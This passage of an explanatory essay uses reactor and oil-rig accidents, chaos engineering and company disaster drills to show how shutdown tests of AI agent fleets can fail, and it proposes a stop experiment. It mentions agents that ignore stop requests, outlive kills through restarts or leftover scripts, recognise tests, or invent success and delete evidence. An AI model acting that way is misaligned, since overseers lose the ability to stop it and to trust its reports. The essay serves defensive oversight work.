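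The ram had a low-pressure closing command for when no pipe was in the way and a high-pressure one for when it might have to cut. A different electrically operated valve controlled each command. The US rules allowed the weekly test to use the low-pressure command, but the emergency systems used the high-pressure one, so the weekly test had a C of zero for the valve needed in an emergency.

One emergency system, the "deadman", was meant to close the ram automatically if an accident cut off power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig. Either of its two control pods, blue and yellow, could do this alone, but both had faults. In the blue pod, bad wiring had drained the main battery. In the yellow pod, the valve for the high-pressure command had two coils, each strong enough to open it alone. The deadman was designed to switch on both, but someone had wired them so that their magnetic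 fields cancelled when both were on. The Board thinks the valve still opened on the night of the accident, because another battery had failed and only one coil received the signal.

This valve could easily have passed a test, because it opened when only one coil was on. Testing the whole deadman system while the blue pod's battery was still good would have closed the ram without showing which pod had closed it. Even the yellow pod alone closed the ram in all three full tests during the first forensic examination on shore, though with a delay in the first, probably because the weak battery gave out partway through. Switching on both coils together would have exposed the bad wiring. The manufacturer and the rig's owner, Transocean, both had written procedures that called for this, but the Board found no record that anyone had followed them.

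During the first examination, a switch on the test equipment for powering one coil or both worked the opposite way from what investigators expected, so earlier reports wrongly stated that the badly wired valve could open with both coils on. Investigators also missed the dead battery until later tests put a realistic load on it, because this type can show a normal voltage without one.

Since the accident, US rules have required a test of the deadman system on rigs like this one. The Board warned in 2014 that a preventer could still pass the industry's standard test if any one of the four computers in its two pods worked, so one with the same faults could return to service. It thought the manufacturer's factory test was a better model. That test checks each computer separately and cuts off power and hydraulic pressure in both orders. During it, the blue pod's wiring fault would have made the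 system fire too early.

Repairing all these faults might not have saved the well. The ram's blades could cut a pipe in the centre of the preventer, but the pipe had bent to one side and part of it lay beyond the blades. The ram closed only partly and punctured the pipe. According to the Board, the crew had closed another ram a few minutes earlier, which sealed the well for a while. High pressure inside the drill pipe, with much lower pressure outside it above that ram, then made the pipe buckle. If so, one safeguard worked properly and created the conditions in which the next one failed. Other investigators explain the bend differently, and the Board couldn't rule out all of their explanations.

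The weekly tests would not have included any of this. The industry does not regularly test whether a ram can cut pipe, because cutting damages the ram. A Norwegian guideline sets a target of less than one failure in 100 for sealing a well, but none for cutting the pipe first. In June 2003, the Deepwater Horizon's ram cut a pipe thicker than its manufacturer advised. This was encouraging, but it was only one success in one set of conditions.

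### Chernobyl: the right command in the wrong state

At Chernobyl Unit 4, inserting the control rods in an emergency could briefly strengthen the chain reaction before weakening it. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a reassessment by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains how.

Most of the rods entered the core from above and had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When an operator pulled a rod all the way up, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water underneath. As the rod came back down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction briefly grew stronger in the lower part of the core. Full insertion took 18 seconds, long enough for this increase to matter.

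The effect of inserting the control rods depended on the state of the reactor. During a turbogenerator test at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods to positions where they could not quickly reduce the reaction. The upper and lower halves of the core were behaving almost like separate reactors. The IAEA's group is not certain what started the power surge that destroyed the reactor, but it considers the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor".

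This fault, unlike those at Browns Ferry and on the Deepwater Horizon, had shown up in tests. Staff measured the effect in late 1983 during the start-up of Ignalina Unit 1 in Lithuania and of Chernobyl Unit 4. The chief designer informed the other plants and proposed that operators never fully withdraw more than 150 rods. Nobody imposed the limit, and a Soviet commission later found it too loose to remove the danger. Many people seem to have believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur, but they did, in almost every detail.

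The 1986 account of the Chernobyl accident blamed the operators for, among other things, blocking an automatic shutdown that it said would have saved the reactor. The 1992 reassessment withdrew this criticism because the shutdown would have inserted the same control rods and might have destroyed the reactor earlier.

The formula for imperfect tests doesn't fit Chernobyl well, because it describes faults that arrive at random and stay until someone finds them. The fault in the rods was there from the first day. It did little harm in most states of the reactor and enormous harm in one, so testing more often in a normal state would not have helped.

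### What a test has to match

The simplest mismatch is between the test command and the real one. The Deepwater Horizon's crew could press a button every week and watch the ram close without ever using the valve that an emergency would use. An AI company's equivalent is a "dry run", in which the stop program lists everything it would shut down but leaves it all running. The list may be complete even if the account that produces it doesn't have permission to stop anything.

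A test also needs to match the load of a real emergency. A battery tested with no load looked healthy, and a single rod tested alone would have had plenty of room for its water. Parts that share a drain or a power supply can each pass a separate test but fail when they all operate at once. In an AI system, a stop command sent to a hundred thousand agents has to pass through the same login service and job scheduler as one sent to ten. Ten thousand separate tests of ten agents each don't show whether those services can handle the full load.

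The hardest condition to reproduce in a test is the problem that prompts the shutdown. Falling air pressure at a boiling water reactor could make a scram necessary and also prevent it, and the state of Chernobyl's core made its emergency rods dangerous. A company might want to stop an AI system because an intruder has stolen an administrator's password, but the intruder may also have changed who can issue the stop. Or it might want to stop agents that are starting new jobs faster than staff can count them, in which case the list of jobs to stop is out of date by the time the command goes out. A test during normal operation includes neither problem.

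The comparison with machinery has limits. Nobody has the failure records needed to estimate C for an AI shutdown, so any percentage put into the formula would be a guess. It is more useful to list the faults and conditions that a test included and the ones it left out. Software has one large advantage over an oil well, because a company can build a copy of its system, disable the login service or flood the scheduler, and try the stop without endangering customers. However, the copy is usually smaller and tidier than the original, and an AI model, unlike a valve, might recognise that it is in a test.

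### If only an emergency is fully realistic

A test cannot perfectly reproduce an emergency without creating one, and nobody should have put a reactor into Chernobyl's state to see what the control rods would do. A more useful goal is to reduce the share of faults that no test can reveal, and to know which faults remain.

Several imperfect tests can do this together if they miss different things. Suppose the owner of the valve that fails on 14% of demands adds a second kind of test every two years, which reveals half of the faults the yearly test misses. The average falls to about 10%, with 4% from faults the yearly test reveals, 1% from faults only the new test reveals and 5% from faults neither reveals. Running the yearly test every month instead would achieve about the same, but would require many more tests.

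The scrams that the NRC ordered in 1980 used the real command, the real pressure and most of the rods at once. They left out low air pressure, so the agency ordered an automatic system that would scram the reactor when the air pressure fell, before the pipes had time to fill. By contrast, the manufacturer's test of the blowout preventer reproduced the loss of power and hydraulic pressure, but not the cold of the seabed, and it did not include a pipe to cut.

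Engineers can use calculation to study some states that are too dangerous to create in a test. Soviet engineers took measurements at Ignalina during start-up, in much safer conditions than those of the Chernobyl accident. They calculated from these measurements that a scram after a drop to half power might strengthen the reaction, and they suspected that closer analysis would find other dangerous situations. The warning was correct and came more than two years before the accident, but nobody acted on it.

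Real shutdowns also provide evidence, if people record enough about them. After earlier scrams at Browns Ferry Unit 3, water had taken between 42 and 54 seconds to reach the 50-gallon switches. On 28 June it took 19 seconds, which helped Lanik show that the east pipes had been nearly full from the start. The NRC's bulletin told plants to check the pipes for water after every scram as well as after the special tests. US rules for offshore wells also require companies to bring a blowout preventer to the surface and inspect it after it has cut pipe in an emergency.

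Testing each part separately still misses failures caused by a combination of conditions. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon could have found and repaired every bad wire and dead battery in the blowout preventer, then successfully tested each ram on a straight pipe in a workshop, and the preventer could still have failed on the night. If the Board is right, the pipe buckled because one ram closed under high pressure shortly before another was activated to cut it. Pipeline engineers understood this mechanism well, but earlier investigators had not considered it, and a test plan can include only the combinations that somebody has thought of.

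## Chaos experiments: breaking parts of a running system on purpose

Internet companies partly get around that limit by breaking something in the live service while customers are using it and watching what the rest of the system does. Engineers still have to choose what to break, but the test happens under real load, with half-finished updates and whatever else happens to be wrong that day.

Breaking parts of a running system on purpose is called chaos engineering, a practice that developed at Netflix, the video streaming company. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) defines it as experimenting on a distributed system, one that runs across many computers, to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in live use. The paper contrasts this with advice from about thirty years earlier to install proven hardware and software and then leave it alone. Netflix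 couldn't follow that advice because its engineers changed code and settings hundreds of times a day. Experiment results also went out of date, so the engineers wanted experiments to run repeatedly and automatically.

### How a chaos experiment differs from other tests

A chaos experiment puts a controlled fault into a running system to check a prediction about how the whole system will behave. An ordinary software test feeds a known input to a program and checks the output, usually before release. Laboratory fault injection uses many of the same faults as a chaos experiment, such as a crashed server or a slow connection, but on a simulator or test machines. *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024), a review of 96 academic and industry sources, describes chaos engineering as a complement to ordinary testing.

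Engineers run chaos experiments on the live system because some failures arise from the interaction of parts that each work as designed. In one of Netflix's examples, a service returns a temporary error, and a cache (a store of recent answers) saves it as if it were a normal reply. Every other program that makes the same request then gets the saved error. Netflix could not build a full copy of its service to test for such failures, and its engineers would have wanted live experiments even if they could, because a copy never has quite the same users or settings.

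O'Reilly's *Chaos engineering*, an online version of a book on the Netflix method, distinguishes tests from experiments. A test checks whether a known property is true or false, whereas an experiment produces new knowledge. The distinction is less clear in practice, since an automated experiment that makes the same prediction every week is effectively a test. The book's advice on when not to experiment is more useful. If engineers already know that a fault will cause serious trouble, the book advises fixing the weakness first, because the experiment would hurt customers without teaching the engineers anything new.

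### Failing the bookmarks

Netflix's bookmarks service remembers where each viewer stopped watching. If it breaks, people should still be able to watch videos, though they may have to find their place again. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Automating chaos experiments in production* to explain their Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP).

The engineers first choose a measure of normal behaviour. Netflix uses the number of videos viewers start each second, which follows a predictable curve through the day. Processor load would be a worse choice because it can rise without any viewer noticing. The engineers then predict that video starts will stay normal when bookmarks fail.

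ChAP then picks 1% of active users at random for the experiment and another 1% as a control group. In the example, 180 servers handle requests from viewers' devices, so ChAP sets up two extra servers for each group, with the same software and settings as the originals. The entry point to Netflix's system labels every request from the experimental users. The label travels with the request through the system, and any program that tries to call bookmarks for those users gets an error. Control users also go through their own two new servers, but with working bookmarks, because moving users to new servers might change something by itself.

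Netflix's usual monitoring data was about five minutes old, too old for an experiment that might be disrupting users' service, so ChAP uses a separate stream that counts successful and failed video starts every second. If the experimental group's service gets too much worse, ChAP ends the experiment early. Afterward, a statistical tool compares the groups more carefully. If the prediction held, the engineers can repeat the experiment on a larger share of users or with a harsher fault, and if it didn't, they have found something to fix.

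An earlier version used less traffic. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an engineer diverts 0.3% of requests for 30 minutes, half to each group.

ChAP has other limits on the blast radius of its experiments, which is the part of the system and its users that an experiment can affect. Experiments run only from nine to five on weekdays, when engineers are at their desks. Together, simultaneous experiments may affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any of Netflix's three regions. No experiment may run while Netflix is moving traffic out of a troubled region, because the move makes ChAP's assumptions about the number of requests wrong.

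### What ChAP found and what it missed

Some of ChAP's findings concerned timeouts, the limits on how long one program waits for another. In one experiment, the engineers delayed calls to another service by about 900 milliseconds. The calling program had a fixed number of workers for these calls, and soon all of them were waiting. It rejected further calls and temporarily switched to its fallback, a simpler standard answer. The timeout was far longer than the other service normally needed, so the fix was to shorten it. Other experiments showed that a service was more important to the business than its owners had thought.

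A fallback can also do harm when it works as designed. Suppose program A normally calls B, which calls C, and C becomes overloaded. B starts returning errors, so A falls back to calling C directly. The extra load on C turns a slowdown into an outage.

The 2019 paper by Basiri and colleagues describes limits of the platform. It could produce only one type of error at each point in the system. For example, one experiment showed that Netflix could cope when a certain service returned errors, but the company also had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them. The platform could also miss problems affecting small groups of customers, because total video starts would barely change if video stopped entirely on one rare brand of television. Error counts are more sensitive, but a single faulty device that keeps retrying can inflate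 them, so the engineers had to raise the error threshold for the automatic abort substantially.

Few teams used ChAP on their own initiative, so Netflix built a second tool, Monocle, to design and run experiments automatically. It scored each possible experiment and skipped any it rated unsafe, for instance where a program had no fallback. This protected customers but limited the experiments to faults the service would probably survive. An engineer had to check each apparent weakness by hand, because service teams would stop trusting a tool that raised false alarms.

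### Choosing among 2¹⁰⁰ experiments

A system of 100 parts, each either working or broken, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of broken parts, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing one per second would take about three trillion times the age of the universe. Even if a team tested only pairs of broken parts, there would be 4,950 to try. At 200 experiments a year, that would take about 25 years, and the system would have changed substantially by then.

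Engineers can choose faults at random, which is simple but seldom hits the rare combination that matters. They can also ask experts, but experts are scarce. Jepsen is a well-known method for testing databases under faults, and Alvaro and Tymon say in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* that, as far as they know, its inventor had found every bug reported with it.

*Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to choose which faults to inject by working backwards from a good outcome, such as a page that loaded correctly. The method traces everything that contributed to the outcome, then looks for faults that could have removed every route to it. Only those faults are worth trying, because if even one route remains, the outcome should still occur.

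Four parts of Netflix's start-up screen show how this saves effort. When a member opens the app, a front-end program normally gets the list of films from a cache. The trace of a successful start therefore contains two parts, the front end and the cache, and losing either might break the screen. Breaking the front end would, obviously. But when the engineers broke the cache, the screen still loaded, and the new trace showed why. The front end had called other services to build the list from scratch, including (to simplify) a group service and a page service. The screen can now load in two ways:

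- front end and cache
- front end, group service and page service

To cause a failure without touching the front end, faults have to hit the cache and one of the two other services. That leaves two more experiments, the cache with the group service and the cache with the page service. This brings the total to four experiments, out of 15 possible combinations of faults. If one of the last two reveals another fallback, the engineers add it to the model and continue. A computer turns the routes into a logical formula and solves for sets of faults that block all of them.

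The 2015 prototype, called Molly, found seven critical bugs in 14 small fault-tolerant systems. It guaranteed that the other seven systems had no such bugs in runs up to a set length, for the faults the researchers considered. One message-passing method was correct if computers could only crash, but it failed as soon as messages could also get lost.

Netflix could not rewrite its programs in Molly's research language, so Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, used records of which services each request had touched. They also could not replay a request exactly, so they grouped requests that touched the same services and treated the next one in the group as a repeat. To avoid blaming the experiment for a stray error, they counted a fault as a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed. Some faults broke error reporting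 as well as the request, so the team treated missing reports as failures.

The start-up screen has hundreds of points where something could fail, and the team estimated that a brute-force search would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. Their method covered the possible combinations of faults in their model in just under 200 experiments. It found 11 new critical failures that could keep people from watching, several of which needed more than one fault. The model included only the services visible in the records and one simple way for each to fail, and the team calls the results preliminary.

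### Whether it prevents outages

Evidence that companies using chaos engineering have fewer outages is much harder to find. *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2025), a newer paper by the group behind the 96-source review, describes that review as qualitative, with no quantitative validation. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 50 articles by practitioners and found growing interest in containing the impact of experiments. But 32 of the 50 came from the websites of vendors, who are unlikely to report that their products don't help.

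*Chaos Engineering in the Wild* examines how 1,275 public software projects on GitHub use chaos engineering tools. Of the 2,410 deliberate faults in these projects, about 45% affected the network, 30% killed a running copy of a program, and only 2.6% occurred inside an application. About half of the projects had 50 or fewer recorded changes, so many are probably small trials. Public code cannot show whether the experiments prevented any outages.

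The best evidence is still the list of specific weaknesses from Netflix, reported by people who built the tools. It shows that chaos experiments find faults that other tests missed. It provides little evidence of how many outages they prevent, but for a shutdown path, finding faults matters most.

Language models have made chaos experiments much cheaper to design. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) describes ChaosEater, a system that uses a language model from 2024 to choose what to measure, make a prediction, plan the fault, interpret the results and repair the system being tested. A run cost $0.21 and took 11 minutes on a tiny web server, and cost $0.84 and took 25 minutes on a model online shop. ChaosEater repaired the web server in all five attempts and the shop in four of five. The researchers limit it to development environments for security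 reasons.

The researchers had deliberately configured the web server never to restart after it went down. ChaosEater correctly identified this as the weakness and changed the configuration so that the server would restart. That is the right repair for a web server, but if someone had set an AI agent never to restart because they wanted it to stay off, the same repair would remove the safeguard.

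### From survival to stopping

Chaos engineering normally checks that a service keeps running when some of its parts fail. Many results that count as successes in chaos experiments are failures in a shutdown test, which checks that a service stops even though its engineers built it to keep running.

Kubernetes is a widely used orchestrator, software that starts programs, watches them and replaces them when they fail. If an operator declares that 1,000 copies of an AI agent should be running and 50 crash, Kubernetes starts 50 more. It does the same if a person kills the 50 because the agents are doing something dangerous. To stop them, the operator has to change the declared number to zero, and another program may undo that change by restoring the old settings from a file.

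Fast restarts make this worse. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) measured a median of 547 milliseconds for one set-up to notice that a process had been killed and restart it. At that rate, if someone killed 50 agents a second in a system of 1,000, about 27 would be down at any moment and 973 would still be working, even though every kill command reported success.

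Netflix's best-known experiments also don't show whether it could shut down its whole service. Chaos Monkey picks live servers at random during working hours and terminates them, which *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes as a check that the system can create new ones automatically. Even years of successful terminations would not show that Netflix could turn itself off. Chaos Kong, the monthly exercise for the loss of an entire Amazon region, is larger but gives no better evidence of this. Netflix cannot take a region offline, so it simulates the loss by redirecting viewers to other regions.

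The same tools can help engineers keep a service running or plan its shutdown. Lineage-driven fault injection searches for a set of faults that blocks every route to a good outcome. Engineers can use that set to find weaknesses to fix, or as a draft list of what to cut in a shutdown. The parts that Monocle excluded from its experiments as too dangerous to break are also likely candidates for the list. For AI agents, the list would be incomplete because a record of requests doesn't show leftover scripts or scheduled jobs.

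### Killing an agent to see it come back

In May 2025, *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* described chaos engineering for groups of cooperating AI agents as largely unexplored. By October 2026, *When Messages Go Wrong* could list several tools that corrupt or delay what agents receive from models, tools and each other. Nearly all of this work measures whether the agents finish their tasks.

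Some chaos experiments kill or interrupt AI agents to test recovery. *MA-Mesh* (2026) interrupts agents partway through a task to see whether the rest of the group can recover. *Four conditions* killed 80 agent sessions at four different points in their work, and all 80 recovered and finished. It also killed the program that routes messages between the agents 20 times, which did not end any sessions. These results are good for reliability, but they also mean that killing the 80 sessions would have failed as a way to shut them down.

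Bernstein's *Chaos engineering*, a page from the manual of an orchestrator for coding agents, describes a command that applies the same idea. `agent-kill` picks a running agent, at random unless the user names one, and sends it a request to terminate. The orchestrator should then detect that the agent's heartbeat, the regular signal that it is running, has stopped. It marks the task as failed, reads its log of the work and gives the task to a fresh agent, or switches to another model if the first seems unreliable. The killed agent should leave no finished code behind, and the task should not be done twice.

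| What happens after `agent-kill` | As a test of recovery | As a test of a stop |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh agent takes over and finishes the task | Pass | Fail |
| Nothing takes over, and the task stays unfinished | Fail | Pass, if nothing else is running |
| The agent dies, but a script it started carries on | May still pass | Fail |
| The agent ignores the request | Shows nothing about recovery | Fail |

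The last row is possible because `agent-kill` only asks the agent to stop, which gives it time to save its work. If the agent ignores the request, the operator has to force it to stop some other way. Another Bernstein command, for an agent that runs out of memory, only writes a log entry, so the log of chaos events may include faults that never happened. Bernstein has a different purpose, so none of this is a flaw. To stop the work, an operator would have to make the orchestrator stop handing out tasks before killing any agents.

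Killing the orchestrator first doesn't solve the problem either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that is told to stop passes the order down to its agents. An orchestrator that dies suddenly can't do this, so the framework adds time limits that end orphaned agents and caps on how many can run at once. *PANDA* (2026), a design for fault-tolerant groups of agents, lets another component watch for orchestrator crashes and keeps a saved copy of the orchestrator's plan for a quick restart. It also recruits backup agents in advance. Because a replaced agent may still be running, PANDA numbers reissued tasks sequentially and kills any duplicate work it detects.

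What an agent starts can keep running after the agent is killed. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examined how people deploy agents. Of 22 systems that create sandboxes (isolated computers for agents to work in) or other resources that cost money, 14 either never release them or release them only through clean-up code that a sudden kill skips. Engineers had taken more care to make sure the work could resume. Of nine systems that worked through tasks in the background and saved their progress durably, eight saved it after every step, so a kill would lose at most one step.

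*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes what a shutdown controller would have to do to stop an AI agent. It would look up everything connected to the agent, cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and withdraw access. Agents must not be able to alter the records the controller relies on. If those records are incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work as well. It also cannot undo changes an agent has already made to somebody else's system.

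### One experiment for a stop

The Netflix procedure can test this with few changes. Suppose a company runs 20,000 coding agents on its own servers, and an orchestrator replaces any that stop responding. The company picks 200 agents for the experiment and 200 as a control group, and gives each group its own machines and copy of the orchestrator. Each agent carries a label that passes to everything it starts, including other agents, scripts, scheduled jobs and rented machines.

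The hypothesis is that within 60 seconds of the stop command, nothing with the experimental label is active, and that nothing with that label becomes active in the next 24 hours. The control group and the other 19,600 agents are expected to carry on as normal.

Engineers inject the fault a minute before the stop by cutting the connection between the orchestrator and 20 agents in each group. They restore it ten minutes later. The orchestrator cannot distinguish a disconnected agent from a dead one, so it starts 20 replacements while the originals keep working. Each group now has about 220 agents, and 20 of them cannot receive the orchestrator's orders. The stop has to reach these 20 by another route, such as model servers that refuse their requests and a command that shuts down their machines. The disconnected agents must stay stopped when the connection returns.

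The company measures the effect of the stop by counting labelled activity in the model servers' request logs, the list of running machines and the login service's records. It doesn't rely on heartbeat messages because, according to Alvaro and Tymon, a missing message may mean a failed component or only a delay. It doesn't ask the agents either, since *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) lists inventing success and deleting evidence among the ways agents fail. Just before the stop, the count should be about 220 in each group. If it is zero, the count is broken. Each group also has a harmless job scheduled for 3 a.m. that writes one line to a file. The line should appear for the control group but not for the experimental group. As in the Netflix trial, missing data counts as a failure.

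Unlike Netflix's control group, this one has the same broken connection as the experimental group but receives no stop command. If the control agents keep running while the experimental agents stop, the recovery system was working and the stop command caused the shutdown. Without this control, a company might turn off automatic restarts for the test, see the agents stop, and learn nothing about whether the command would work in an emergency.

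The company needs one abort rule for harm to everyone else and another for a stop that doesn't work. If each of the other 19,600 agents finishes three tasks an hour, together they finish about 980 a minute, and chance alone moves that number by about 31 either way. The company can abort if it falls by 10%, which would happen by accident in roughly one minute in a thousand. The same 10% rule would go off constantly if applied to the control group, which finishes only about ten tasks a minute. Under this rule, the company aborts as in any chaos experiment, by withdrawing the stop command and letting the agents go back to work.

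The other rule applies if labelled activity continues after five minutes, or if the count rises above 250 at any time. Ending the experiment in the usual way would hand work back to agents that have just failed to stop. The abort must therefore cut the power or network to the group's machines, through a route that the experiment hasn't used and that the company has tested beforehand.

A result of zero would be good evidence about restarts, replacements, forgotten scripts and scheduled jobs, and the company could repeat the experiment after every important release. Raising the share to 5% and then 25% of agents would make the evidence more convincing. But the comparison with Netflix becomes weaker as the share grows. One viewer's failed bookmark is much like another's, so 1% of viewers can represent the rest. A shutdown has to work everywhere at once, and an experiment on 200 agents cannot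 put the full load on shared services or test whether an orchestrator in another region will pick up the abandoned work. No experiment within ChAP's cap of 5% of regional traffic could do so. Netflix ran experiments at more than one scale, with Chaos Monkey running every weekday and a test of losing a whole region once a month.

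## Drills: rehearsing the people and organisations that must act

In the experiment on 200 coding agents, the engineers choose when to send the stop command, agree beforehand who will send it, and have the right login page open. In a real emergency, someone first has to notice that the agents are doing harm, perhaps at three in the morning while the only manager who can approve a shutdown is on a plane. Engineers run chaos experiments mostly to learn how machines behave, so an organisation has to run a drill to find out how its people would respond.

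Internet companies call their largest drills game days, after a programme that Jesse Robbins, a trained firefighter, created at Amazon in the early 2000s. USENIX's *GameDay*, a report on a talk by Robbins, defines a game day as an exercise that builds resilience through large-scale fault injection across critical systems. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator announces that a data centre has lost power, whereas on a game day somebody disconnects it and the staff find out as they normally would.

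Game days and chaos experiments both break real systems, but Netflix's experiments affected few users and could end automatically, while a game day can disable a whole building for several days. The organisers of a game day mainly watch whether engineers and managers can find the problem, agree on a response and carry it out.

### What only people can get wrong

An emergency shutdown can fail before anyone sends the command. People have to notice the emergency, believe the alarm, know who may order the shutdown, find a way to send the command and accept the consequences.

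The operator at Philadelphia noticed the first alarms but thought a pump had lost flow. At Salem, the operators had a correct display but didn't trust it. Tests of the alarms and the display would have shown that they worked.

Authority is harder to test, because on an ordinary day everybody is available to ask. In one of Google's drills, the organisers pretended that an earthquake had cut off the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. A system for approving internal business decisions switched to its backup as planned, but it was useless because all the important approvers were in Mountain View, and only they could change the list of approvers.

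This is a common-cause failure with people in place of circuit breakers. Suppose either of two managers can order a shutdown, and each answers the phone within five minutes 80% of the time. If their absences are independent, at least one answers in time 96% of the time. If they share an office and the emergency cuts it off, neither can answer, and adding a third manager in the same office doesn't help.

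Drills are weakest at testing whether people will accept the consequences of a shutdown. Michael Vermeer doubts that AI companies would use a switch, given what a shutdown would cost them. The same doubt applies just as much to a night-shift engineer who thinks a false alarm will end her career. She can learn in a drill that she has the authority to stop the system, but she knows nobody will blame her for using it that day. Kripa Krishnan, who ran Google's drills, found that a team's handling of earlier failures best predicted its willingness to take part. Teams were eager if they had looked for causes and reluctant if they had looked for culprits. That history probably also affects who dares to press a stop button.

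### How Amazon and Google ran theirs

Before a drill at Amazon, Robbins held company-wide briefings to announce an incident on the scale of a destroyed data centre. People usually had a few months to prepare, but they didn't know which data centre would be affected or exactly when. The organisers then switched off the power to a real facility. For one drill, Robbins wrote a minute-by-minute script of a fire, and the organisers phoned the operations team with updates while posing as building staff.

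Several of the resulting problems concerned the response itself. Sometimes the drill disabled the monitoring that should have reported it. Robbins saw another kind of problem at companies he later advised, where teams had to install software on 1,000 new machines at once and found that the installation system wasn't designed for that many.

Google's reliability engineers founded its Disaster Recovery Testing programme, DiRT, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, a chapter in a book on chaos engineering. One of the first scenarios, in 2007, was a zombie attack on a data centre. Krishnan said in *Google Vs. Zombies* (Claburn, 2013) that the exercise becomes "more of a people problem" because zombies go after the people.

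*Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes how DiRT grew. At first, teams only had to write safe tests of the services that users see, and some of those tests weren't very useful. The organisers staged their first big outage on the servers that store Google's source code, and the earthquake exercise came later. By 2012, DiRT was a yearly event in which hundreds of people worked around the clock for three or four days. It also covered finance, security and human resources. Staff knew the week or month three to four months ahead, but not the hour. The organisers barred some key experts and leaders from helping, so that others had to manage without them.

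They also had rules to limit the damage:

- Technical staff from several teams review every test in advance, and every test needs a plan for undoing it.
- A command centre follows all the tests and reverses any that go wrong.
- A team that already knows its service can't survive a test may declare that it has failed and skip it. No team may declare in advance that it has passed.

Even so, DiRT has caused accidental outages and lost revenue.

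Google's emergency phone plan shows why one drill isn't enough. In the first DiRT exercise, just one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the line held only 40 callers. During another call, somebody put the conference on hold, so everyone heard hold music, and Google learned that it needed a way to remove people from a call. Each problem had concealed the next, so if Google had stopped after one drill and one repair, it would have had a phone line that most of its staff couldn't join.

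The earthquake drill also exposed shortcuts. Some teams had planned to move their services from the lost data centre to their own desktop computers, but the organisers disconnected the headquarters too. The outage also broke the login systems in ways few people expected, which locked most teams out of their computers. In another drill, a data centre had to run on generators for a long time and needed a large amount of diesel. The staff on site didn't know where to find Google's written procedure for emergency spending, and one employee offered to put a six-figure bill on his personal credit card.

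When a DiRT drill triggers an alert, Google pages the engineer on duty but tries to mark the message as part of a drill so that real problems take priority. The engineer therefore practises responding to an alarm, but not deciding whether to believe it. In one drill, the organisers brought down the building that housed the paging system. When they restored it, some people received thousands of messages at once and had no way to tell which were real.

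### Facebook's two rhythms

Hurricane Sandy hit New Jersey in October 2012 and spared Facebook's data centres in Virginia and North Carolina, but it alarmed the engineers in California who ran them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meet Project Storm, Facebook’s SWAT team for disaster-proofing data centers* (2016), about two dozen technical leaders then organised small drills and repaired what broke, and in 2014 they took a whole region out of service. Jay Parikh, then head of engineering, recalled that another senior executive couldn't believe they would really do it. Users probably noticed nothing, but a lot broke internally.

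Facebook publicised these "storm" drills so widely inside the company that even the staff who restocked the kitchens at headquarters knew about them from signs on the walls. For one drill the team forgot to tell the other offices, and the strange traffic surprised engineers there. Because those engineers had no warning, that drill may have been the programme's most realistic test of detection.

Yearly or even quarterly drills were too rare to keep up with changes in the software. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) reports that before Facebook began regular tests, its emergency tools often slowed the response to a disaster because they had "atrophied" while everything around them changed. Facebook replaced them with a system, also called Maelstrom, that moves traffic out of a failing data centre by following a runbook, a list of tasks in a fixed order. Facebook's engineers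 used it in two kinds of test.

In a drain test, Maelstrom sends a data centre's traffic elsewhere as if the building were failing. Facebook ran several of these a week, at varying times of day, and each time chose the data centre that had gone longest without one. The first drain tests took more than ten hours, even though they covered only the web servers. By 2018 Maelstrom could move all user-facing traffic out of any data centre in less than 40 minutes. In the quarterly storm tests, engineers also cut off the traffic between internal services, stopped the copying of data and isolated the building from the network.

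Operators use the same runbooks in drain tests and in real disasters. If a task doesn't reach its expected result, Maelstrom halts the tasks that depend on it and waits for a person, which happened about once in several dozen tests. In a real disaster the operator may override the check, but Maelstrom logs every override and engineers review it afterwards. Facebook originally hoped to take people out of the process entirely, but gave up because encoding their judgement would have made the system far too complicated.

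Maelstrom alerts the operator when a task takes longer than the 75th percentile of earlier runs. About a quarter of normal runs take that long, so one runbook with 79 tasks would produce about 20 alerts per drain if the rule were applied literally. Operators would learn to ignore that many alerts, so Facebook presumably allowed some margin.

| Drill | What the organisers take away | Warning to staff | How often |
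|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon GameDay | Power to a data centre | Months ahead, without place or exact time | Every so often |
| Google DiRT | Data centres, offices and key people | Three to four months ahead, without exact time | Yearly, for several days |
| Facebook drain test | Traffic to one data centre | Automated, so operators hear only of problems | Several a week |
| Facebook storm test | Traffic, data copying and network links | Company-wide notices | Quarterly |

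Like Netflix's experiments, these drills rehearse keeping a service running rather than shutting it down, and a drain test succeeds when all the work continues elsewhere. Veeraraghavan and colleagues warn that if a malicious request caused the failure, moving traffic to healthy data centres will spread the failure, so Maelstrom moves a little traffic first and waits. An operator who has practised draining every week might respond to a misbehaving group of AI agents by moving them to another region, where they would keep running.

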